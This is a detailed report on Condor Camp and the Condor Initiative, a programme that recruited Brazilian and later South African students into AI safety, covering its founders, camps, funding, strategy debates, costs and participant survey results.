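# Condor Initiative and Condor Camp: recruiting Brazilian students into AI safety

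## Founders, organisers, funders and timeline

Condor Camp was a residential programme, about a week long, that introduced Brazilian university students to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It later narrowed its focus to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. The first camp took place in 2022. Two more for Brazilians followed, then one in South Africa in November 2024. The programme had reportedly wound down by June 2026.

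The camp was a field-building project, meaning that it aimed to bring people, skills and institutions into a research field rather than do the research itself. Most of its known funding and early staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many people in EA hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and the camp's first organisers used that term when recruiting. Rethink Priorities (2022), the research organisation where the project began, said the project aimed to engage "world-class talent in Brazil for longtermist causes" and to support the country's EA community. By the third camp, the focus was AI safety.

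The names "Condor Camp" and "Condor Initiative" overlap. In 2022 "Condor Camp" meant both the team and the workshop it ran. "Condor Initiative" was in use by the first half of 2024, when ML4Good (2024), a network of AI safety bootcamps that began in France, advertised a course in Brazil in partnership with an organisation of that name. *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a 2024 funding application from Condor Camp, describes the camps as the best known of Condor Initiative's projects. So Condor Initiative was the organisation and Condor Camp its main programme, though even the people involved did not always use the names this way. *Renan Araujo*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of one founder, calls the organisation Condor Initiative, while Araujo's own website calls it Condor Camp, "an educational nonprofit".

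### The people

Renan Araujo is the only founder whose name is public. He is a Brazilian lawyer with a degree from the Federal University of Pernambuco and a master's in criminal justice policy from the London School of Economics. Before he turned to emerging technology, he worked in a criminal court and led a nonprofit that advised people in prison. After a research fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project, a longtermist legal research group, he joined Rethink Priorities in February 2022.

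His new team there, General Longtermism, had about five full-time staff on average and looked for new projects that might reduce existential risk. Condor Camp started as one of Araujo's research projects and soon became his main job. In a November profile, Araujo (2022) described the work as "scalable movement building" in low- and middle-income countries, with Brazil and Latin America as the test case. Rethink Priorities wrote that he "cofounded and ran" the camp, which implies at least one other founder, but neither Rethink nor Araujo names one.

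Carmen Csilla Medina succeeded Araujo as director. In a testimonial on *Existential Security Incubation*, Rethink Priorities' page about its support for new projects, she credited Rethink with the "conception, creation, and growth" of the camp. She wrote that she took over after the pilot and "a year of experiments", which puts the handover at roughly the second half of 2023. Medina was still running Condor when it went to South Africa, and she published the results of that camp.

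Araujo stayed on as an adviser. He moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, where he became a research manager and led its international AI governance work and its policy fellowship.

Rethink's role also changed. It began as an incubator, with the camp as an internal project that was run by a Rethink employee and would eventually either close or become independent. In a review of its first five years, Rethink Priorities still counted Condor Camp among the projects it had launched. By the end of 2023, however, Rethink Priorities (2023) listed the camp among the outside projects for which it acted as fiscal sponsor, alongside the AI research groups Epoch and Apollo Research. A fiscal sponsor is a registered nonprofit that lets a project operate under its legal status. It receives tax-exempt grants on the project's behalf, handles payroll, accounts and legal compliance,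 and charges a fee, while the project's leaders keep control of their work. This was practical for a small Brazilian programme with an American funder, because Condor could take grants and pay staff without first setting up its own charity.

Two other staff members appear in public sources. Leo Arruda, who had co-founded the EA group in São Paulo in 2015, worked on community strategy. His profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listed that role alongside co-coordinating EA Brazil with Juana Martinez and managing Doebem, a Brazilian charity evaluator. Condor and the national EA group therefore shared at least one organiser for a time. Medina mentioned the other colleague in her report on the South African camp, but only as "Carolina", with no surname or job title. She wrote that Carolina had left to pursue other projects and that the team had therefore relied more on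 its South African partners for operations.

### The camps, 2022 to 2024

Condor ran four camps and helped with one technical bootcamp.

| Date | Programme | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 3 August 2022 | First camp (pilot) | Cusco, Peru | 13 |
| Probably 2023 | Second camp | Not on record | Not on record |
| 10 to 15 February 2024 | Third camp | Mexico City | 17 places for Brazilians |
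| 18 to 28 July 2024 | ML4Good Brasil bootcamp | Brazil | Not on record |
| November 2024 | Condor Camp South Africa | South Africa | 24 |

The pilot brought 13 Brazilian students to Cusco. Rethink Priorities called it a ten-day workshop but gave dates that span only six days, and did not explain the difference. The longer figure may include travel or preparation. For 2023 the team planned another camp, AI safety hackathons, the first introductory EA course in Portuguese, sessions at a regional EA conference, and workshops for students who had competed in international science olympiads. These plans are presumably what Medina meant by a year of experiments, but it is unclear how many went ahead.

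No public source gives a date or place for the second camp, but it must have taken place between the end of 2022 and late 2023. Rethink had run only the pilot by the end of 2022, and in its 2024 application Condor reported surveying the second cohort twelve months after their camp and the third cohort six months after theirs. If both surveys went out at the same time, the second camp took place around August 2023, a year after Cusco, but nothing confirms that they did.

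FGV's *Condor Camp*, a news item from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university that sent several of the students, gives the dates of the third camp but not the year. The camp almost certainly took place in February 2024. February 2023 is very unlikely, because only weeks earlier the team had run just one camp and was still looking for money. February 2025 is impossible, because Condor had already counted three camps, and followed up the third, before it went to South Africa in November 2024. The students also attended a Latin American EA conference, which may explain why a camp for Brazilians was held in Mexico City.

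The camps recruited Brazilian students, and the organisers sometimes wrote of "our Camps in Brazil", but the two camps whose locations are known were held elsewhere, one in Peru and one in Mexico.

The programme that did take place in Brazil was ML4Good's bootcamp in July 2024, a ten-day course in deep learning and AI safety for people from Brazil and neighbouring countries who could already code. ML4Good had previously run such courses in Europe. Condor was the local partner and later listed the bootcamp among its own achievements.

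The South Africa camp, the last on record, was the first for students from outside Latin America. Condor had planned for 22 students and took 24. It worked with AI Safety Cape Town, a local group that was to keep supporting the students afterwards.

### The money

The pilot's funders are not public. Araujo organised it as a Rethink employee, so Rethink's General Longtermism team must have covered at least his time. That team spent about $721,000 between January and November 2022, mostly on salaries, but Rethink Priorities did not report the camp's cost separately.

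One possible source is the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The fund had recommended $700,000 to Rethink for research and projects on humanity's long-term prospects, which could include a student camp. But nothing published connects the fund to the camp, and Rethink had other donors. At the end of 2022, Condor was publicly seeking funds for 2023.

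Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded Condor Camp. Its first grant was $301,197 in June 2023, according to *Condor Camp* (2023), an entry in its grants database. The second was $652,465, according to the entry *Condor Camp* (2024). That entry gives no month, but Longterm Wiki's *Condor Camp*, which draws on the funder's data, dates the grant to January 2024, shortly before the camp in Mexico City. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, includes the second grant in its own portfolio.

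Both awards came from Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme, which aims to enlarge the community of people working to reduce such risks. Open Philanthropy described the camp both times as a place for Brazilian students to discuss existential risk, and kept that wording in 2024 even though the camp had by then turned to AI safety. The awards were modest by the programme's standards. Open Philanthropy gave $653,072, about as much as the second award, to a single translation project, and in 2025 it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

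Within Latin America, though, Condor was a large recipient. Its two grants total $953,662, which is more than the roughly $800,000 that a June 2026 survey of AI safety work in the region gives for all of Open Philanthropy's field-building grants there. The survey's figure is its author's belief rather than a count, and it cannot be right if it is meant to include Condor, so the grants database is more reliable.

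Condor had much less success with other donors. For the South African camp, it sought $25,000 on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, on top of $50,000 of its own. Medina's Manifund account shows $656 received. Nearly all the money for that camp must have come from elsewhere, most likely from funds Condor already held. Two grants from one foundation make up almost everything Condor is known to have raised, so it depended heavily on that foundation's continued interest. The last grant on record is from January 2024.

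### The winding down

Condor continued for some time after South Africa. Medina published the results, and in later comments on Manifund she still referred to her work at Condor Initiative in the present tense. Other evidence suggests that Condor ended, but not when. In a later version of his profile, Arruda wrote that he "previously worked" at Condor and described himself as co-director of EA Brazil.

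The same June 2026 survey gives the clearest report of the closure. It describes Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, a programme at a university in Mexico City, as the two best-known entry routes into AI safety in Latin America, and says both have wound down. Its author attributes this to the thinness of the field in general, and warns elsewhere that programmes with only one or two funders are fragile. That warning fits what is known of Condor's finances, but the author does not apply it to Condor specifically. Condor itself has not publicly announced the closure, dated it or given a reason. The cause is not public, though a lost grant, the departure of key staff or a decision that the camps were no longer worth running would each fit the known facts.

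## Why recruit for AI safety in Brazil, and what could go wrong

The original case for Condor Camp was about finding gifted young people in developing countries. Araujo made it in two short proposals on the EA Forum in early 2022, neither of which mentioned AI. AI safety became the camp's main purpose about a year later, after a financial scandal had damaged EA and ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream subject. By then Araujo had become more worried about the harm that projects like his could do.

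### The 2022 proposals

The first proposal, *CEA for the developing world*, responded to a call for ideas from the FTX Future Fund. *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) offered $5,000 for each idea that the fund liked enough to put on its website. The competition ran from 27 February to 7 March 2022, so the proposal probably dates from then. The other proposal follows the competition's entry format, and Araujo very likely posted it in the same thread. The first camp opened in Cusco less than five months later.

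The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the main organisation that builds the EA movement. Araujo argued that it concentrated on students at top universities in rich countries because they were nearby, culturally familiar and fluent in English, and because talent was easy to find there. He thought this missed a great deal of talent elsewhere. An organisation based in Brazil or India could reach those people more easily, since it would work in their language and know which local universities mattered. It would hire local leaders and could set its own strategy, for example by running nationwide prizes instead of supporting student groups one at a time. He also expected it to make EA more diverse, give CEA some competition, and prepare the movement for unexpected shifts in geopolitical power.

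His second proposal developed the idea of prizes into a national contest that would select school leavers and early university students for raw talent, altruism and the ability to get things done. Winners would accept conditions, such as a two-week EA fellowship or even a year's work on an EA project. Araujo thought Brazil and India were the best places to start because they were more open to Western ideas and philanthropic money than China or Russia. He also listed the Philippines, Indonesia, Argentina, Nigeria and Mexico.

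Condor Camp looks like a modest version of this second plan. It selected students nationally and gave them a short, intensive introduction, though the reward was the camp itself rather than a cash prize. Araujo has not publicly said that the camp grew out of the proposal, but its timing and design suggest that it did.

Neither idea won an award. Beckstead (2022), in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, reported close to 1,000 entries and said the fund preferred concrete projects to ones that only promoted EA or longtermism. A similar suggestion by Jared Mueller, for EA communities at universities in Africa, Asia and Latin America, received a $1,000 honourable mention. Mueller named the University of São Paulo as one promising campus.

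Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, commented on Beckstead's announcement with a warning about two other entries that also applies to Araujo's plan. He wrote that taking EA to a new country means passing on a tradition of knowledge, which requires a highly competent local group. Such groups are scarce, he wrote, and without one the effort will often fail or do harm. Araujo had presented prizes as attractive partly because they needed relatively little expertise to run. If Kulveit was right, a prize could attract plenty of able students and still go wrong because nobody nearby could teach them.

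### Growth, crisis and mainstream attention

In June 2023 Araujo published an account, which he called a rough draft, of how conditions for this work had changed. He wrote it for a fortnight of public debate that West organised because leaders of EA organisations seldom discussed strategy in public (West 2023, *EA Strategy Fortnight (June 12-24)*). Araujo drew on his experience at Condor and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), by which he meant developing countries with almost no AI safety community.

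He called the period up to November 2022 the growth phase. Money was relatively easy to get. The Future Fund had just opened, and *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) names FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as the main source of its parent foundation's money. Funders would pay for experiments, and many LMIC projects counted as experiments. Condor ran its pilot in Cusco during this phase.

Organisers at the time usually presented AI as one longtermist concern among several, alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, and talked about future generations. Araujo found this awkward in countries with obvious, urgent problems. With Brazilians, he sometimes explained instead how an unlikely catastrophe could worsen familiar problems, as COVID-19 had disrupted schools, health systems and economic growth. Talk of human-level AI seemed strange to most people, but he thought it carried little risk because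 few of these countries had a clear route into the field. In his view, smart generalists without deep knowledge of AI safety could therefore lead projects.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Kahn (2022) reported that billions of dollars earmarked for good causes had vanished, and that the collapse had called into question the philosophy behind the giving. Beckstead, who had run the ideas competition, resigned as chief executive of the FTX Foundation (Fortune, 2022). In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy said it had no money in FTX but was pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those for EA community growth, for what it hoped would be about a month. It expected to fund a smaller share of proposals afterwards, because its own capital had fallen over the year and FTX's former grantees would be looking for money.

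This fits Araujo's recollection that every grantmaker became slower and warier for a time. He guessed that experimental projects, and so LMIC projects, suffered most. He also said that young organisers in poorer countries were less able to wait for funding, because they more often help to pay their family's bills and feel they have few chances to build a career. Some had moved on by the time funding returned, and others no longer wanted to live with the uncertainty.

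FTX and scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people had damaged the community's reputation. Araujo had heard from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were warning newcomers away from AI safety, calling it unrigorous and akin to a doomsday cult. Condor participants were among those warned. He thought this put some people off and limited what some projects could achieve, though he described the evidence as anecdotal and did not say how many students Condor lost. Brazil, unlike countries with an established AI safety community, had hardly any local researchers whom a doubtful student could ask for another opinion.

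During these months Araujo argued for more caution. He wrote a memo for EA Brazil on the challenges of building longtermism there. Although he was running an AI safety field-building project himself, he also wrote a memo for a meeting called the Summit on Existential Security in favour of slowing such work worldwide. He still saw some value in careful work during the crisis, because competent organisers could give interested people accurate information while the press focused on AI's links to controversial billionaires.

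Araujo dated the third phase, mainstream attention, from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. ChatGPT had already made the technology familiar, and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings soon brought even existential risk into Brazil's national news. Students could now discuss extreme scenarios without seeming eccentric and could more easily justify changing careers. Funding was still scarcer than before the crash, but Open Philanthropy had resumed its grants, and Condor received its first in June 2023.

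The public was also increasingly seeing AI safety as separate from EA. Projects that had covered several causes were turning towards AI, and Araujo named Condor as one of them. The change suited the camp because AI had become the easiest of its subjects to explain, and a camp about AI had less need to defend EA or longtermism. The original case for finding overlooked talent changed little. On his website, Araujo says Condor aims to give talented Brazilians the skills and connections to work on AI governance, and to make that field more international. When the organisation expanded in 2024, Condor Camp again wrote of reaching a new pool of highly talented people, this time in South Africa.

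### The risks Araujo saw

Despite the increased attention, Araujo still didn't think anyone should rush in. He worried most about what he called poisoning the well, where poor early work spoils a country's view of AI safety. During the crisis this danger had come from scandal, but by mid-2023 it came from competition, because many groups wanted to talk to officials about AI. A minister who met an amateurish safety group could turn to someone else, and the group might not get another chance.

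Araujo therefore advised new organisers to start small by teaching a few colleagues or looking for talented students, to avoid heavy publicity at first, and to ask experienced people for criticism early. He thought only people with a track record and good feedback should approach senior decision-makers. Some newcomers wanted to begin with policy research or lobbying, which he thought was usually a mistake. He also noted that people in many LMICs might find early feedback more threatening and less useful than it was.

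This was a considerable change from 2022, when he recommended a prize that would quickly make EA famous and prestigious across a large country. A camp for 13 students was much closer to his later advice.

Araujo also worried about speeding up AI development. Governments in developing countries often feel they must catch up on AI, and may treat safety as a luxury for countries that are already ahead. Araujo compared this with environmental policy in Brazil, where presidents of both left and right have presented conservation as a burden that rich countries can more easily bear. An organiser could present safety work as a way to catch up, but that argument could also encourage a race. Araujo gave the example of the UK prime minister, who had recently combined talk of safety with a promise to speed up British AI capability. He thought anyone leading this work needs their own solid understanding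 of AI safety and governance, so that they can recognise policies that sound safe but would have the opposite effect. When a reader replied that it was too late to worry much about acceleration, Araujo agreed that the concern had lessened but thought it still applied.

The same thing can happen with individuals. Araujo had met people who accepted the arguments for AI safety, left an LMIC for a fellowship abroad, and ended up doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He acknowledged that the line is often blurred, since some safety research also helps developers build stronger systems. Others never took to safety. At one EA conference, at least three people told him they wanted to build AI apps. He thought poor teaching made this outcome more likely, but he proposed no specific safeguard. The problem is hard for a camp like Condor to avoid, because it looks for students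 with strong technical skills, whom AI companies also want to hire, and tells them that AI may be the most important technology of their lives.

Araujo only briefly mentioned low counterfactual impact, which means that a programme makes little difference compared with what would have happened without it. The most talented students might find international opportunities anyway. His 2022 proposals contain the partial reply that existing programmes overlook these people, but this reply is weaker for more selective camps. According to FGV, seven of the 17 places for Brazilians at Condor's third camp went to students from a single school of applied mathematics. These students could probably have found good careers without help, though a camp could still have changed what they worked on if they had not already come across AI safety.

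His last worry was that more people might worsen the debate and make good research harder to find among the bad. He cited one well-informed person's view that candidates for AI safety teams had not improved in recent years despite the field-building.

Araujo ended with reasons he might be wrong. Perhaps organisers should move faster, while the public is interested and before others set the terms of the debate. Or perhaps they should stop, because field-building mainly advances AI capabilities and does more harm than good. LMICs may also differ so much that his advice would not apply in a given country, or perhaps anywhere beyond his own context.

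### The debate in 2026

In 2022 Araujo counted Brazil's openness to Western ideas and money as an advantage, but by 2026 both were in dispute. The June 2026 survey, whose author is Brazilian, sorts Latin America's AI safety efforts into three approaches. People can fit into the laboratories, fellowships and think tanks of the global North. They can build alternatives in parallel, as Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence did by coordinating LatamGPT, an open model trained on regional text. Or they can adapt Northern methods to their own needs and influence the global agenda that way. The author prefers this third approach.

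In one example of reshaping, two Brazilian policy institutes, ITS Rio and CEBRI, proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. Bottino, a project director at ITS Rio, presented it as part of a second wave of AI governance that would consider inclusion, innovation and local context as well as risk.

Condor seems to fit the first approach best, although its organisers never used these categories. The survey supports this reading, since it mentions the "fit in" route immediately after reporting that Condor had closed. The camp offered Brazilians skills and contacts for a field whose main employers were abroad, and Araujo himself went on to work at an American think tank. Condor's plans also had traces of the third approach, since it hoped to diversify the field's thinking and to create local momentum in Africa. Newer groups emphasise local work more. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs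 in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes an event meant to build communities that could produce research outside the traditional Northern centres.

Some critics argue that focusing on existential risk draws attention, money and legitimacy away from work on AI systems that already harm marginalised people, an argument associated with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. For many in Brazil, the pressing question is dependence on foreign technology. According to a summary by UMass (2026), Carolina Rossini argued in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that the real global challenge is technological sovereignty, not simply safety.

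The survey's author takes the objection seriously but thinks gradual disempowerment, an idea Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025, connects the two concerns. On this view, people could lose control of AI without a sudden takeover, as economies and governments come to need human beings less. Latin Americans have long described something similar when writing about economic dependency and the loss of sovereign decision-making. A camp that started from this connection might have been easier to defend to a sceptical Brazilian professor than one that started from longtermism, though nobody has tested this.

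Foreign funding adds to the difficulty. American EA donors pay for nearly all AI safety programmes in the region, so the survey's author finds it reasonable for local institutions to fear being made to serve someone else's agenda. Almost all of Condor's known money came from one American foundation, which exposed it to this suspicion. However, the professors' reported complaints were about rigour and cultishness, and there is no evidence that funding troubled them.

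One reader, who had studied the options for people starting AI safety careers in Chile, replied to the survey that Latin Americans strongly prefer local projects but can seldom show that these would achieve much. The reader thought that most of the best opportunities were, regrettably, in the United States, China, the United Kingdom or the European Union. If so, Condor was right to direct its students abroad, even if this left Brazil with few senior people to build institutions around.

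In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026) asked whether a Latin American would have to move to the United States to make a difference, and pointed out that many influential policy jobs there require US citizenship.

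## How a camp was run and what it cost

In its 2024 application for money to run a camp in South Africa, Condor Camp explained how it expected a week-long camp to reduce the risk from AI. The team would find talented students who were curious about AI safety but saw no clear way into it. At the camp, experts would bring them up to date on the field and coaches would help them plan a career. A local group would then keep in touch with them so that they applied for suitable openings within six to twelve months. Condor presented this as the model that had already worked with Brazilians.

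### Finding and choosing students

Condor aimed its advertising at leading universities. For South Africa, it also planned to consult people who recruited for similar programmes and to design a rigorous selection process. Condor's selection criteria are not public, but some figures from Rio de Janeiro give an idea of who got in.

At least two schemes pay for gifted students to live in Rio, according to impactRIO, a student AI safety group started there in July 2023 with support from Condor and others. The students come from all over Brazil and have usually won medals at science olympiads. The seven FGV students at the Mexico City camp all held scholarships from their university's Center for the Development of Mathematics and Science, which is probably one of these schemes. If so, Condor was recruiting students whom others had already selected for talent.

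Eleven people from impactRIO applied to Condor Camp and five got in. The group also advertised the camp more widely, and six other students got in. impactRIO did not say which camp this was or how many of the other students had applied. Condor had helped to start impactRIO, so the group's members were not typical applicants, and their acceptance rate of almost half doesn't show how selective the camp was overall.

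Condor also wanted people who were new to AI safety, because a camp could change their careers a great deal, while someone who already planned to enter the field might do so without one. This preference is hard to apply strictly, since the students most likely to want a week of AI safety are those who already know something about it. impactRIO's members could take a ten-session AI safety course, so some of the five may not have been newcomers. However, the group's director wrote that no other students at the university had known about AI safety before the group began, so a student who first heard of the field through impactRIO might still have owed the introduction partly to Condor.

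### The week itself

Lectures, which Condor called masterclasses, covered technical alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and governance (the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use those systems). Students also taught one another through lightning talks of a few minutes each, and tried practical exercises with the speakers as mentors.

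Other sessions dealt with what to do next, including career workshops, panels, and office hours when students could take their own questions to an expert. Participants in Mexico City also wrote proposals for projects to complete after the camp. Condor revised the programme after each camp and said it had learned to pay attention to the order of the sessions. It has not published a timetable or reading list, so it is hard to judge how deep the lectures went. A week could give students an overview of both areas, but hardly enough training to do research in either.

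The Mexico City camp is the best documented of those for Brazilians. One of the seven applied mathematics students told FGV that her degree in data science and AI had been essential to making the most of it, which suggests that at least some sessions were fairly technical. Another, Aguiar, was already studying for a master's degree. Two more FGV students returned from earlier camps, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator. New participants could talk to them about an experience they had recently had themselves, and the returning students gained some experience of running a camp.

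FGV gives the camp's last day as 15 February, while Aguiar gives it as 16 February and confirms that the year was 2024. The difference may come from EAGxLATAM, the conference that followed. This Latin American meeting for people interested in EA ran in a Mexico City science museum from 16 to 18 February and drew 253 people. *EAGxLATAM 2024 retrospective* reports that the organisers scheduled fewer talks to leave more time for one-to-one conversations, and that participants made about 12 new contacts each.

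Pairing the camp with the conference was useful because the camp was meant to introduce students to people in the field, and one flight from Brazil could serve for both events. It also kept the camp close to EA while Condor was concentrating on AI safety. The conference covered poverty and pandemics as well as AI.

### Support and further training

Students who wanted to continue in AI safety after a camp had few ways to do so in Brazil. impactRIO's director could name only about five Brazilians who worked full-time on AI safety research, and thought that students at the university would not find a supervisor in the field. Student groups partly filled this gap. impactRIO ran courses on alignment and governance using material from BlueDot, but it remained an unofficial club. In 2024 the university objected to its existence and temporarily stopped supporting it.

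CondorXL was a programme in deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems, for alumni who needed stronger technical skills. José Pedro Faustino, a mathematics and computer science student at the University of São Paulo, first heard of AI safety at Condor Camp. He later received a grant to work through an established deep-learning curriculum, then created CondorXL from scratch and taught it himself, according to the *Contributors* page of Dovetail, a research group he joined. The programme's dates, length and number of students are not public.

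ML4Good Brasil, a July 2024 bootcamp that Condor helped to run, offered similar training to people who had not attended a camp. ML4Good gave the location only as "Brasil". Participants built a version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. They practised reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and tried out interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. There were also talks on governance and on testing models for dangerous abilities. The course ended with a two-and-a-half-day project, career planning and individual mentoring.

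Teaching, food and lodging were free, and participants who could afford it paid for their own travel. Aguirre's *CV* lists a teaching assistant job there from when Aguirre was studying economics at the University of São Paulo. Eight people from impactRIO applied and three got in, as did two other students the group had reached.

The bootcamp was much more hands-on than Condor Camp. A student could reasonably have taken the camp first, to decide whether AI safety interested them, and then the bootcamp. Condor has not said how many people did both.

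### The South African camp

Condor planned a camp in South Africa lasting seven full days and eight nights, with six speakers, four organisers and three volunteers for an expected 22 students. It budgeted about $70,000. Its own money and the sum it sought on Manifund would have covered that budget and most of a $6,000 reserve for unexpected costs.

AI Safety Cape Town was central to the plan. Condor knew how to run a camp but had no base in South Africa, and it worried that a Brazilian programme might not suit students there, so it wanted local advisers and organisers to help adapt it. After the camp, the Cape Town group would encourage students to keep learning, tell them about opportunities and hold them to their plans to apply.

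The group was apparently connected to AI Safety South Africa, which Hyams founded to bring people into work on catastrophic risks from AI. AI Safety South Africa's event page *AI Progress* describes its speaker as a writer and facilitator at AI Safety Cape Town. The two may be one organisation that changed its name, though neither has publicly said so.

Medina reported that the camp cost significantly less than expected, at $61,004 in total, or about $2,540 for each of the 24 participants. However, the items in Condor's report add up to about $66,400.

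| Item | Planned | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Venue, conference rooms and meals | $32,000 | $37,853 |
| Flights and land transport | $14,000 | $10,955 |
| Speakers and local organisers | $12,500 | $10,900 |
| Merchandise, materials and photographer | $2,200 | $1,300 |
| Liability insurance | $1,500 | Not listed |
| Grants for students' projects | $8,000 | Not listed |
| Staff food and lodging before and after the camp | Not listed | $2,600 |
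| Survey after the camp | Not listed | $1,420 |
| Hardware rental and miscellaneous | Not listed | $1,408 |
| Sum of the items | $70,200 | $66,436 |
| Total given by Condor | About $70,000 | $61,004 |

The first four items in Condor's spending list add up to $61,008, almost exactly the stated total. Condor probably left the smaller items out of its sum by mistake, though it may have paid for them from another budget. If they belong in the total, the camp cost about $2,770 per participant.

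The saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Condor had set aside $8,000 for small grants to help students carry out projects after the camp, and the list of spending includes no such grants. Without them, the original plan came to about $62,000, so Condor spent roughly what it had intended on the camp itself, or slightly more if the smaller items are included. It may have paid the grants later or from other funds, but if it dropped them, it saved money by cutting support that was supposed to keep students involved.

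Both figures leave out the regular salaries of Condor's staff, so the full cost was higher. The second Open Philanthropy grant would have paid for about ten camps at the South African price, but Condor is known to have run only two camps and helped with one bootcamp that year. Salaries and flights from Brazil to Mexico presumably took a good part of the money, though no public accounts show how Condor spent it.

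ML4Good's bootcamps were cheaper than Condor's camps. One of its organisers told Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp cost about €30,000 on average for some 20 people, or €1,500 each, and that Brazil was among the less expensive places. ML4Good's main expense was paying teachers, assistants and other staff. It expected most participants to pay for their own travel, whereas Condor budgeted for flights. Travel explains only part of the difference, because the South African camp cost nearly $2,100 per participant even without it. Condor spent most of its money on the venue and food, so a plainer venue would have been the obvious way to save.

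Condor also planned a shorter camp in Singapore for Southeast Asians aged 18 to 25, from 17 to 19 December 2024, with all costs paid. People could register their interest through an online form, Condor Camp's *Condor Global Southeast Asia*, but there is no public evidence that the camp took place.

The form also lists Oxford, Mexico City, São Paulo and "Aranwa Valley" as earlier camp sites. The last is probably the Sacred Valley near Cusco, which has a hotel called Aranwa. The second camp may therefore have been in São Paulo or Oxford. The list has four locations, but Condor had counted only three camps before South Africa, so it may include a shorter programme.

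### How a camp could fail

Condor's application listed five ways in which the South African camp might fail, with a remedy for each.

| Possible failure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Students find the ideas too strange | Present them scientifically, involve respected organisations and encourage criticism |
| The camp misses the most talented students | Advertise at top universities across Africa, consult experienced recruiters and select rigorously |
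| Students become interested but do nothing afterwards | Offer project grants, build a close group, stay in touch and pass students on to AI Safety Cape Town |
| The camp does not suit South Africa | Involve local advisers and organisers, and adjust selection after feedback |
| Students would have done the same without the camp | Advertise to and select people who are new to AI safety |

The first remedy, inviting criticism at the camp, responds to a problem Condor had already met in Brazil, where professors had warned its participants. Students would at least hear objections while experts were there to answer them.

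The second and fifth aims are harder to combine because, as Araujo noted, the most talented students might find opportunities anyway. Choosing people who are new to AI safety helps only if they would not soon have come across it without the camp, and they became more likely to do so as news coverage of AI grew.

All five failures are ways a camp could achieve too little. The list leaves out the harms Araujo feared such projects could do. Condor called these five only some of the most important and offered to discuss the subject further, so its organisers may have had plans for the others.

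## What participants did afterwards

Condor surveyed the students twelve months after its second camp and six months after its third, and 70% replied. Condor reported that 4% were in AI safety positions, while many more had tried some research, organised local groups or begun to change their career plans. The camps recruited university students, so it was early to expect many of them to have jobs in the field, but no later follow-up of these cohorts is public.

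### The Brazilian results

| Result | What it measures | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Has an AI safety position | Not stated |
| 23% | Has engaged in AI safety research | Not stated |
| 25% | Works on AI safety community building | Not stated |
| 32% | Has shifted towards an AI safety career | Not stated |
| 47% | Found the camp very helpful for their career | Not stated |
| 76% | Agrees that the camp contributed to their progress in AI safety | Follow-up respondents (90% in the third cohort) |
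| 87.5% | Rates the camp's activities and opportunities 4 or 5 out of 5 for usefulness, in hindsight | Follow-up respondents |
| 82% | Thinks similar outcomes unlikely or very unlikely without the camp | Third cohort only |

Only the first three results describe what alumni were doing, and they may overlap, since a student who does research can also run a local group. The categories are also loose. Condor's examples of positions were a research assistant at GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, and a fellow at SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs beginners with research mentors. The SPAR fellowship is closer to training than to a job. Condor did not define a shift towards an AI safety career, which could mean anything from starting a new degree to only intending to change careers.

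The number of people behind the percentages is also unclear. If Condor's two examples of positions were held by different people, at least two alumni had positions, and two people would be 4% only in a group of about 45 to 57. The smallest group that would produce all five of the top percentages is 53. In that case, two people had positions, 12 had done research, 13 were building communities, 17 had shifted towards AI safety careers and 25 had found the camp very helpful.

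But 53 replies at a 70% response rate would mean about 76 people attended the two camps, which is hard to believe given that the third camp had only 17 places for Brazilians. Condor may have included alumni of its other programmes, or different numbers of people may have answered each question.

The missing replies also make the 32% figure uncertain. If it refers only to people who answered the survey, then out of every 100 participants, 70 answered and about 22 of those had shifted towards AI safety careers. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the other 30 had shifted, to 52%, if all of them had. It is probably closer to 22%, because people who have lost interest in AI safety have less reason to answer a survey about it.

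### Would they have done it anyway?

Condor took the 82% as a sign that the camp had changed participants' career plans. If all 17 Brazilians at the third camp answered, this was 14 people. Their answers are weak evidence that the camp changed their plans, though it would have been a bad sign if most had expected to do the same things without it.

The students could not know what they would have done without the camp. They had some reason to answer generously, because they had just received a free trip abroad from people who might help them again. The question was also vague. A student who met a collaborator in Mexico City could truthfully say this was unlikely to have happened without the camp, even if they would have found AI safety another way a few months later. That was a real possibility in 2024, when AI was constantly in the news and a student group in Rio already taught AI safety.

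A better test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Condor could have contacted both groups after a year and asked the same questions about jobs, research and applications. If 32% of participants and 20% of the near-misses had moved towards AI safety, the camp's estimated effect would be roughly 12 percentage points rather than 32. Condor had some suitable people to contact, since six of the eleven applicants from the Rio group did not get in.

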